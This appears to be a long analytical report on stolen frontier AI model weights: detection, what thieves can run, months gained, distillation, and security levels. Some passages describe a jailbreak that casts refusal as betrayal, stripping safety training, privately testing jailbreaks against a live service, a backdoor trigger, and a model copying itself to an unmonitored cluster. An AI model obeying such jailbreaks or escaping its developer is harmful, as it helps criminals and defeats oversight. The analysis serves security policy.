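Criminals usually have to sell something or threaten someone to make money, so silence is stronger evidence against a criminal theft than against a theft by a state. Suppose the observer splits the 30 percent evenly between the two, and gives a criminal theft a 70 percent chance of being public by now and a state theft 20 percent. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate for a criminal theft from 15 percent to about 5, and the estimate for a state theft only from 15 percent to about 14.

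Hearing nothing about a theft is most reassuring for old models, which are no longer worth stealing, and least reassuring for the newest. If a secret theft has a 20 percent chance of coming out each year, one from three years ago has had about a 49 percent chance of coming out by now, so hearing nothing lowers a 30 percent estimate that it happened to 18 percent. A theft from two months ago has had only about a 4 percent chance, so the estimate falls only to 29 percent. Dean's scenario, in which China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month, was optimistic about how quickly a theft would be discovered.

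All these percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good figures. The 30 percent in particular could be far off in either direction. The professionals polled for Dean's forecast strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, but people who work in security may be inclined to expect break-ins.

Politicians with good reason to publicise a theft have not announced one either. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its five main findings include the claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", which refers to distillation. None of the five is about stolen weights. The members would presumably have made a proven theft a headline, so its absence is slightly stronger evidence against a theft than silence usually is. But the report also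 has a classified annex, and a theft known only to intelligence agencies would belong there.

### Asking the companies

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and what they were doing to prevent it. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

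None of the five companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Khanna wrote as a member of the minority party, which could not issue a subpoena by itself, so the companies were free to answer vaguely or not at all. Alper also reports that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed case. The difference may depend on whether leaks are counted.

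Full answers would be useful because they would cover failed attempts, which outsiders almost never see. If a company had caught and stopped a dozen state operations, that would show that states want its weights and that it can detect at least some attempts to steal them. A report of no attempts would be harder to interpret, because the company might not be a target or might be unable to detect the attackers. For a leading developer, the second explanation is more worrying. Answers to Khanna's questions about security measures would help distinguish the two only if someone independent could check them.

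## What can a thief do with a stolen model?

A secret theft matters only if the thief can use the weights. Nevo and colleagues wrote that stolen weights give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, the study's first author, said that a thief also needs the architecture, computing power for inference and some understanding of machine learning. He called these "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights. He is right about a thief who wants to run one copy, but some uses take a great many copies, and then hardware becomes the main obstacle.

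### From a file to a working model

A weight file is a long list of numerical tables, and the sizes of the tables show much of the model's architecture but not all of it. For example, according to the cloud provider Lambda, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in 93 blocks. For each token, it uses 16 of 896 "experts", or sub-networks, plus two shared ones. Someone with only the weights could count the blocks and the experts, but the number 16 is a setting that developers usually keep in a small separate file. The thief would have to find it by trial and error, and a wrong value would make the model's answers worse or nonsensical. Banerjee's claim in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture is therefore only roughly true.

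The thief may not have to guess at technical details. Banerjee expects that a thief who can take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

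The thief then needs serving software, which spreads the weights over several processors and runs requests through the model. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for open-weight models, sometimes with code from the model's developer. Nobody publishes a version for a closed model, so the thief's engineers have to adapt one of these programs or steal the developer's software.

Running a model can take some work even when it is public. In the summer of 2026 a user described on Hugging Face how they got K3 running on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. A pre-release version of vLLM put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each processor instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for the model to work in. The user switched to SGLang and made two fixes to the settings, and the model then worked, though it took 13 minutes to start. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*,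 a guide to an earlier Kimi model from the supercomputing centre Discoverer, covers everything from installation to tuning memory use. A few competent engineers could do all this, though a lone amateur would probably struggle.

### One server or a hundred thousand processors

Memory determines the minimum hardware a thief needs. The processors have to hold the entire model, including experts that are idle for a particular token. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with 128 gigabytes to spare.

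That margin is thin, because the processors must also store a running record of each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to a model of exactly this size and precision, recommends at least 16 processors for long conversations. That figure is for the H800, an older chip with less memory, but vLLM also used 16 processors in its H200 test. Storing each parameter in half a byte leaves more room. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives a memory requirement of about 640 gigabytes for a later Kimi model compressed this way, and one server can easily hold that.

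Nvidia rates the eight-processor server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts, roughly what four or five electric ovens draw. An ordinary office building could supply that without anyone noticing. Developers don't publish the size of their closed models. If one were a 10-terabyte file, it would need at least nine such servers, which would still fit in one room.

One loaded copy can also do many jobs at once. Lambda ran K3 on two servers with a total of 16 newer Nvidia processors and gave it 32 requests at a time. The model produced nearly 300 tokens a second in total, or about nine per request. That is around 420 words a minute for each request, several times faster than a good typist.

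At the same ratio, 200,000 instances would need 100,000 processors, or 12,500 servers. Even at the older server's 10.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling. An experienced operator could run more instances on each processor and might need a few times fewer processors, but would still need tens of thousands. A criminal group can buy, rent or hijack a few servers, but only a state or a very large company can assemble tens of thousands of processors, and it would have trouble hiding them.

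A country with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have plenty to run one. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, he told them, and Huawei was able to deliver just 16,000. If those 16,000 chips matched the Nvidia processors in Lambda's test, a generous assumption, they could hold 1,000 copies of K3 and run 32,000 instances at once.

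An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's network would also need hardware. Banerjee includes such self-copying among his reasons for theft and imagines the model escaping to a cluster that nobody monitors, but somebody has to own that cluster and pay for its electricity.

### What the thief escapes

When a thief runs the model privately, no provider can watch the requests, close the account or cap the number of questions. Criminals already try to avoid such controls. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec captured with a decoy server. The tool searches for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet, then uses them to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. Like the LLMJacking gangs, the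 criminals make the owner pay and don't risk having their own accounts banned.

But they were still using somebody else's model, which might refuse their requests. So they added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, which told the model that it was a companion devoted to the operator and that refusing was betrayal. A gang with its own copy could instead train the refusals out once, and it wouldn't lose access when the owner noticed the bill.

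Training a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests appears to be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and another that took roughly 100 examples. Even if the cost grew in proportion to the model's size, doing this to a trillion-parameter model would cost less than $3,000.

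Those experiments used much weaker models than today's, but more recent warnings are consistent with them. Microsoft and Nvidia told companies in 2026 that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If a company can damage the safeguards by accident, a thief should find it easier to do so on purpose. A frontier developer might have found a more durable kind of refusal training that nobody outside has been able to test, but Google DeepMind's safety framework assumes otherwise.

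A stolen copy can also help the thief attack the developer's live service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors them. A stolen copy would be much better for this than a similar model. The thief could try thousands of jailbreaks in private and send only the successful ones to the developer's servers, where the model works with the provider's tools and customers' data.

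### What the thief still lacks

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the team that made them, and that team keeps working. RAND reports that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the developer could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. The stolen model stays the same unless the thief has people who can improve it.

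The weights teach the thief little about how to make the next model. But Banerjee notes that if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could get some of the company's secrets by asking the model for them. Otherwise, the thief would have to steal the training methods separately, and would then need the data and processors to apply them. Liang's figures show how large the need for processors is. DeepSeek already knows how to train strong models, yet he described the shortage of chips as "basically unsolvable" for now.

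How much value a stolen model loses when newer ones appear depends on what the thief wants it for. Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless. He agreed that newer models matter when countries are competing for economic strength, but he was more worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible". For that purpose, it makes no difference if the developer has a better model a few months later.

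### Uses, from the least hardware to the most

| Use | Hardware to run the model | What else it takes | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing or selling the file | None | For a sale, a buyer who trusts the file | Anyone who has it |
| Help towards a weapon | One server or a few | Materials, equipment and practical skill | A small group |
| Hidden cyber operations | One server to a few dozen | Attack tools and people to direct them | Criminal groups and most states |
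| Faster AI research | Thousands of processors or more | Researchers, and more processors for experiments | States and large companies |
| Public resale | Data centres about as efficient as the developer's | Customers, and a way to hide the theft | Very few at a profit |

**Getting help with a weapon** needs the least computing, since a person can ask only so many questions in a day. The thief mainly has to remove the model's refusals. The model may explain a procedure, but someone still has to obtain the materials and carry it out. Some people are willing to try such things. Nevo recalled that within a month of GPT-4's launch, somebody had used it to build ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. It didn't get far, and Nevo was not worried about that agent in particular.

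**Cyber operations** need more computing power because agents work through long series of steps. If each of the 100,000 steps in the captured attack tool took 500 tokens, the whole run would take 50 million. A single instance on Lambda's two servers would need about two months to write that much. Thirty-two instances splitting the work would finish in about two days, not counting the time spent reading files and waiting for the target's computers. A criminal group could therefore run a serious campaign from a cupboard full of equipment, and an intelligence agency could run dozens.

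**Faster AI research** is the most valuable use of a stolen unreleased model, according to Banerjee. He imagines a rival country stealing an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster and using it to speed up its own research. In a similar scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an American developer has paused work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to create stronger ones.

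A fivefold speed-up would be hard to reach without a great deal of hardware. If a laboratory spends five months of a ten-month project waiting for experiments, and the stolen model makes everything else five times faster, the project still takes six months, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The model's instances would also compete with the experiments for the same processors. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A thief with DeepSeek's resources could have the same model and still get far less research out of it.

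### Why public resale rarely pays

*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a processor's memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the original provider's advantage. Banerjee thinks resale would rarely make money. He argues that a state like Russia has neither the processors nor the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices.

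The prices of open-weight models support Banerjee, because anyone may run these models without paying for training. GMI Cloud gives K3's price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the 16 processors in Lambda's test would have earned about $29 an hour, or roughly $1.80 per processor. That has to cover the processors, electricity and staff before there is any profit. A larger, better-tuned system would earn more per processor, but so would every legitimate competitor's. Spheron, which benefits when customers rent processors to run models themselves, compared Mistral's models and concluded that renting made sense for control over data, "not for cost".

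*CloakLM*'s argument is plausible for companies that already own efficient data centres. A developer that has to earn back its training costs may charge well above its running costs, so a thief with equally good hardware could undercut it. But a company of that size would be selling the stolen model in public, and Banerjee points out that the developer could check for its own model by training it to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. The case for resale is strongest for an unreleased model that is better value than anything on sale. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the thief.

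A thief doesn't need a data centre to sell the weights privately. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million, though he doubts the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would also have to trust that the seller hadn't tampered with the model. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models, which then output project credentials whenever a certain trigger appeared. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model file's cryptographic signature, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish what it is. An intelligence agency that bought a model from criminals would probably have no signature to check.

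### Which thieves gain most

Stolen weights alone are most useful to a thief who has everything else needed to use a frontier model but can't train one. The clearest case is a state with good engineers and tens of thousands of processors, enough to run a frontier model widely but not to train one. It could use the model for espionage, military work and AI research at the same time. A state that can train a nearly equal model itself would mainly save time by stealing one.

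Criminal groups can run a stolen model but often have cheaper options, such as hijacking a model someone else is running or downloading an open-weight model with the refusals already removed. A stolen model helps them only to the extent that it is better than these alternatives. The advantage could be large if it can find software flaws that the free models miss, and very small if they want to write fraudulent emails.

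A small group that wants a weapon could gain a great deal from a single copy of a stolen model, if the model contains information that open-weight models lack. The group would more likely get that copy from another thief than steal it from the developer.

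## How much earlier does theft give the thief the capability?

The months gained by theft run from the date the thief starts using the stolen copy to the earliest date the thief would have had an equal model by other means. Those means include training a model, distilling one, downloading an open-weight model and, for many purposes, paying for the developer's service. If the thief would have had an equal model before the stolen copy was in use, the theft gains no time.

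### A worked case

Suppose a developer finishes a model at month 0 and releases it to customers at month 3, and somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model at month 7. A thief who gets a stolen copy running at month 2 has the capability five months before the open-weight release, while a thief who takes until month 6 gains only one month.

Copying the weights uses up some of this time. At 10 megabits a second, a 10-terabyte file takes about three months to copy. A thief who starts at month 0 and then needs two weeks to set the model up has it working at month 3.5, a gain of 3.5 months. With a fast connection, the gain would have been 6.5 months. A developer can therefore take away much of the value of a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its network, even if it doesn't prevent the theft.

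Unreleased models are more valuable targets because stealing them gains the thief more time. In this example, a theft before release gains up to seven months, compared with at most four afterwards. An unreleased model also has no substitute, whereas after the release in month 3 the thief could buy access, which is enough for any purpose the developer allows.

| What the thief wants | Earliest alternative | Gain if the copy runs at month 2 | Gain if it runs at month 6 |
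|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming help | The developer's service, month 3 | 1 month | None |
| Help that the service blocks | An open-weight model, month 7 | 5 months | 1 month |
| A model as good as the one its own laboratory will finish at month 5 | Its own model, month 5 | 3 months | None |
| An ability that nobody publishes until month 12 | An open-weight model, month 12 | 10 months | 6 months |

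Nobody knows these dates in advance, and the uncertainty makes theft somewhat more attractive. A thief whose copy runs at month 6 gains one month if the open-weight model is certain to appear at month 7. If the model is equally likely to appear at month 5 or month 9, its average date is still month 7, but the thief gains either nothing or three months, an average of 1.5 months.

The time between finishing a model's training and releasing it varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Companies may well release models sooner after training now. They also keep some models for their own use, and for those the unreleased period has no fixed end.

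### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a thief cannot train a frontier model, the head start they gain from theft usually depends on when the next good open-weight model comes out. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model at the time was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 percent of reruns on resampled benchmark data. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag was six months. An earlier Epoch analysis,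 covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months.

Epoch expects its figure to be too low, if anything. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

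The lag also changes from day to day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months.

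On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. The head start from stealing Fable 5.2 depends on when an open-weight model reaches 368, and these past lags give only a rough forecast of that. The lags are measured from a model's release, so a thief who steals a model before then also gains the time until release.

### The lag in hacking ability

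An average over many skills may understate the lag in the dangerous ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this for cyberattacks in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months.

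AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. It warned against assuming that open-weight models would keep up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

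Z.ai's GLM-5.3 partly closed the gap with the best closed models in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, in which GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that test, the lag was about four months. Using a broader index of cyber benchmarks, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

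American officials and executives have described a bigger gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure the most dangerous hacking skills, so this doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, but the later measurements fit a gap of six months better than one of 12.

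AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. While only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can use them to find and fix those flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. In the worked case, defenders get the model at month 3 and attackers get an open-weight equivalent at month 7, so defenders have four months. If a thief has a working copy at month 2, the thief is a month ahead of the defenders.

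The lag between closed and open models will stay short only if companies keep publishing weights. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has lengthened overall, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial ones. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. If Chinese companies also closed their best models, free alternatives would arrive later, and stealing a closed model would give the thief a longer lead.

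### Copying through the front door

Distillation is another route to the same capability, and it requires only the stronger model's answers, not a break-in. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

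The US government later made such accusations too. According to @IT, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House stepped up its charges of illicit distillation and hinted at bans and sanctions. In September, US agencies issued a statement on distillation by six Chinese companies. The developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights.

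How much capability moved this way is unknown. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since DeepSeek had by far the fewest and still makes some of the strongest open-weight models. Distillation on this scale also supplies too little data to replace pre-training. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where a few good examples of reasoning or tool use can help a lot.

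Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation closes the expensive final gap between a strong base model and a near-frontier one, but doesn't explain China's whole lead in open-weight models, which also rests on good researchers and substantial computing power. This is the opinion of a venture capital firm that invests in the industry, not a measurement. Measuring distillation's effect would require the same company to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the accused companies could run that experiment.

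Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The followers' lag of several months is surprisingly small given that gap, which is indirect evidence that something is helping them. It may be distillation, but it may also be talent, published research or more efficient training.

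The open-weight lag already includes the effect of distillation, so counting distillation as a separate head start when estimating the months gained by theft would count it twice. If Moonshot distils Claude and publishes the result, the measured lag already reflects how quickly it did so. Any crackdown on distillation that worked would therefore lengthen the lag and make the weights more worth stealing.

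Outsiders also can't distil a model until they can query it. They can begin on the day of release, as MiniMax nearly did, but not while only the developer's staff have access. This gives a thief another reason to prefer an unreleased model.

### A finished model or the recipe

A spy who cannot get the weights might steal the developer's algorithmic insights instead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that this was the more urgent worry. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to train the model, whereas companies were already working out the methods for far more powerful systems. He therefore thought companies needed top-level security for their algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for their weights.

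Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the secrets' value on how fast training methods improve. He put the gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, so after two years a developer needs only a tenth of the computing power for the same result. If American companies were two years ahead and a rival took everything they had learned, the theft would help the rival as much as a cluster ten times larger. He suggested a range of ten to a hundred times.

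Stolen weights give the thief a finished model once, while stolen methods speed up its research, or let it do more with its computing power, for as long as it would otherwise have lacked them. Suppose stolen weights save the thief five months and stolen methods make its research 25 percent faster. The methods would save 2.5 months after 10 months and five months after 20, and beyond that they would save more time than the weights. But the advantage stops growing once the thief would have found the methods itself or read about them in a published paper, which may well happen before month 20.

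Using stolen methods also takes different resources from using stolen weights. The methods are of little use to a gang or a small state, which cannot train a frontier model even with perfect instructions. They are most useful to a rival developer with its own researchers and processors, which may gain more from them than from the weights.

Insights are much harder to protect than weights. Dean compares about two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of text a month. On those figures, stealing secrets takes about two billion times less bandwidth than stealing weights, though he puts it at around a million. He thought that around 1,000 people at a leading company could reproduce important secrets from memory, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, compared with the 38 that RAND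 found for weights.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know the whole of any valuable method. ISL1 and ISL2 extend normal company practice. At ISL3 a company formally classifies its insights and separates its networks. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings, strict vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would change researchers' daily work. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights deserve this protection.

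Aschenbrenner was more hopeful that AI companies could keep their breakthroughs secret. He guessed that only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, and pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret although an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. But AI companies recruit heavily from a field where publishing was normal until a few years ago, whereas employees of trading firms don't usually expect to publish.

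In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. No public evidence shows that they did, though secrets shared in conversation would leave little evidence. He also expected the best closed models to pull far ahead of the open ones unless their secrets leaked. They have not pulled far ahead. The average lag measured by Epoch grew only from three months to four, and the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank. Leaks could explain this, but so could distillation and open publication by Chinese companies, so the lag is not much evidence for or against leaks.

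### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario that Dean's forecast accompanies, is the best-known account of how theft could affect a lead. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025. In it, China trails the best internal American models by about six months until early 2027, when it steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, from the fictional company OpenBrain.

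The assumed six-month gap still looks reasonable. If a company keeps a model to itself for two months and open-weight models match it four months after release, open models trail the internal frontier by six months. In the scenario, Chinese companies share their methods fairly freely before the theft, because they have more to gain from openness than to lose. Dean expects them to become secretive once they are close to the lead, and to protect their secrets better than anyone else for part of 2027. The theft frightens the US government into helping OpenBrain, which Dean thinks would still need about a year to go from SL3 to SL5. By then the stolen model would be long out of date.

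This is all a forecast. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that, at publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Agent-2 can't be stolen until a model like it exists, so the date of the theft is at least as uncertain as the date of the model's arrival.

### What the Soviet spies saved

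Atomic espionage is the historical case in which people have tried hardest to estimate how much time theft saved. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and other spies confirmed parts of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American design. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which makes the gain two years, give or take a year. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress had estimated that espionage saved at least 18 months.

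Stealing the bomb design did not save the Soviet Union more time because the country was short of uranium and still had to build reactors and a plutonium industry. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, estimated that this alone had saved about a year in starting the first reactor. A shortage of processors may similarly limit an AI programme that has stolen another developer's methods.

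Using the secrets took work as well. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, feared the intelligence might be a deception, and Soviet scientists checked much of it by repeating the experiments. They had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Beria's project tested the American copy first because it was sure to work. The 1951 test of the Soviet design fits Holloway's estimate quite well, since it shows that Soviet physicists could design a bomb by about then.

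The atomic spies stole insights rather than a finished product. *Situational Awareness* compares stealing weights to an enemy receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. That comparison is closer, because a stolen model works without any new industry beyond the hardware to run it, so the atomic case probably understates how much time weights could save a thief. But it may also overstate the time saved, because developers now publish nearly equal models a few months after the leading ones, and nothing similar happened with bombs in the 1940s.

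How much the two years mattered depends on what happened during them. The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and historians still disagree about how much the bomb influenced Stalin's decision to approve the invasion. If the bomb did influence him, a fairly modest gain in time had very large consequences.

### Is a few months worth worrying about?

Theft matters little for everyday uses such as phishing emails or cheaper programming, because general-purpose models are three to six months behind the frontier and the thief could wait. It matters more for dangerous uses, where the lag is longer and defenders need the time, and more still for models that nobody has released.

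The most important reply is that developers may soon make more progress each month. In the previous section's example, a model that does everything but the experiments five times faster makes research about 1.7 times faster overall. Suppose a developer has such a model, and a rival without one is six months behind. Each month, the developer makes 1.7 months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes one. After ten months, the rival is 13 months' worth of progress behind. If the rival had stolen the model at the start, and had the processors to make equal use of it, it would have kept up with the developer. The benefit of the theft would have grown from six months' worth of progress to 13 over those ten months.

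At this point the difference between stealing weights and stealing insights largely disappears. A model that does research speeds up the thief's progress, as stolen methods do, and can find new methods that the thief would otherwise have had to steal. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of such a model just before a rapid acceleration, because it could let a country that had been far behind catch up with the leader.

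But if followers speed up as much as leaders do, a gap that used to take them six months to close might take three or four. The thief would then gain fewer months, but each would contain more progress, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. In the example, an open-weight model with the same research ability might appear after four months, and the rival's gap would then stop growing at about nine months' worth of progress. The reply therefore depends on followers not getting the same speed-up soon, either because nobody publishes the models that provide it or because followers lack the processors to use them.

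Aschenbrenner also argued that a theft does harm even if America stays slightly ahead, because a lead of one or two years leaves time to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of one or two months means a race with no time for caution. This assumes that the leader would have spent the extra time on safety, which a company with rivals at home may not do.

The lag is a rough test of whether acceleration favours the leaders. If their models were already speeding up their research in a way that followers could not copy, open-weight models should be falling further behind. So far the measurements are mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capability grew by a month between its two studies, while AISI's estimate for cyber capability shrank by several months. But both compare only models that the public can use, and a growing lead would show up first inside the companies.

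## When does weak security make training the model a net harm?

Training a model does net harm when the damage to expect from everyone who steals it is greater than the good it does in the developer's hands. A short formula shows what the comparison depends on, although nobody knows the right numbers to put into it:

V = B − (p₁ × h₁ × m₁ + p₂ × h₂ × m₂ + p₃ × h₃ × m₃)

V is the value of training the model. B is the good the model does while the developer holds it, minus any harm the developer and its customers cause with it. Each product in the brackets covers one kind of thief, where p is the chance that this thief gets the weights, h is the harm it would do with them in a month, and m is the number of months gained.

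### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Let the benefit be 100, in arbitrary units, and suppose there are three kinds of thief:

- A criminal group, or an insider who passes the file to one, does 80 units of harm a month and gains five months, so its theft costs 400.
- A state that steals the model in a routine operation does 30 a month for five months, which makes 150.
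- A leading state that makes the model a top priority does 50 a month, because it has the data centres to use the model widely. But it gains only two months, because it would soon have trained a nearly equal model itself. Its theft costs 100.

The chances of theft are guesses too, loosely based on RAND's levels.

| Thief | Harm if it gets the weights | Chance at SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 | At SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
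| Criminals or insiders | 400 | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Routine state operations | 150 | 60% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Top-priority state operations | 100 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| **Expected harm** | | 300 | 160 | 69 | 18 |
| **Value of training** | | −200 | −60 | +31 | +82 |
| **Value if all the harms are halved** | | −50 | +20 | +66 | +91 |

Only the security differs between columns. At SL2 the model does three times as much expected harm as good, while at SL5 theft cancels less than a fifth of the benefit. So it could be wrong for a developer to train a model even if the developer is right that the model would be good for the world in its own hands.

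The security level determines whether training does net harm only if the harms are between a third and about five and a half times those in the table. If they were smaller, training would be worthwhile even at SL2, and if they were larger, it would do net harm even at SL5. A developer that disagrees with the table's numbers can check whether its own estimates fall outside this range.

Moving from SL2 to SL3 brings the biggest improvement, 140 units. Of those, 100 come from keeping out criminals and insiders, although a leading state still has an 80 percent chance of getting in at SL3. Moving to SL4 adds another 91, and SL5 adds 51 more. So security can be worthwhile even if it can't stop the strongest states. Those states don't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either, and some would try to keep the stolen weights to themselves.

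This result depends on the assumption that criminals do the most harm. With the other numbers unchanged, SL3 is the most valuable step only if the harm from a theft by criminals is more than about 167. Below that, SL4 is more valuable. A developer at SL2 has a strong reason to reach SL3, but the total there is still −60, so reaching it would not justify training this model.

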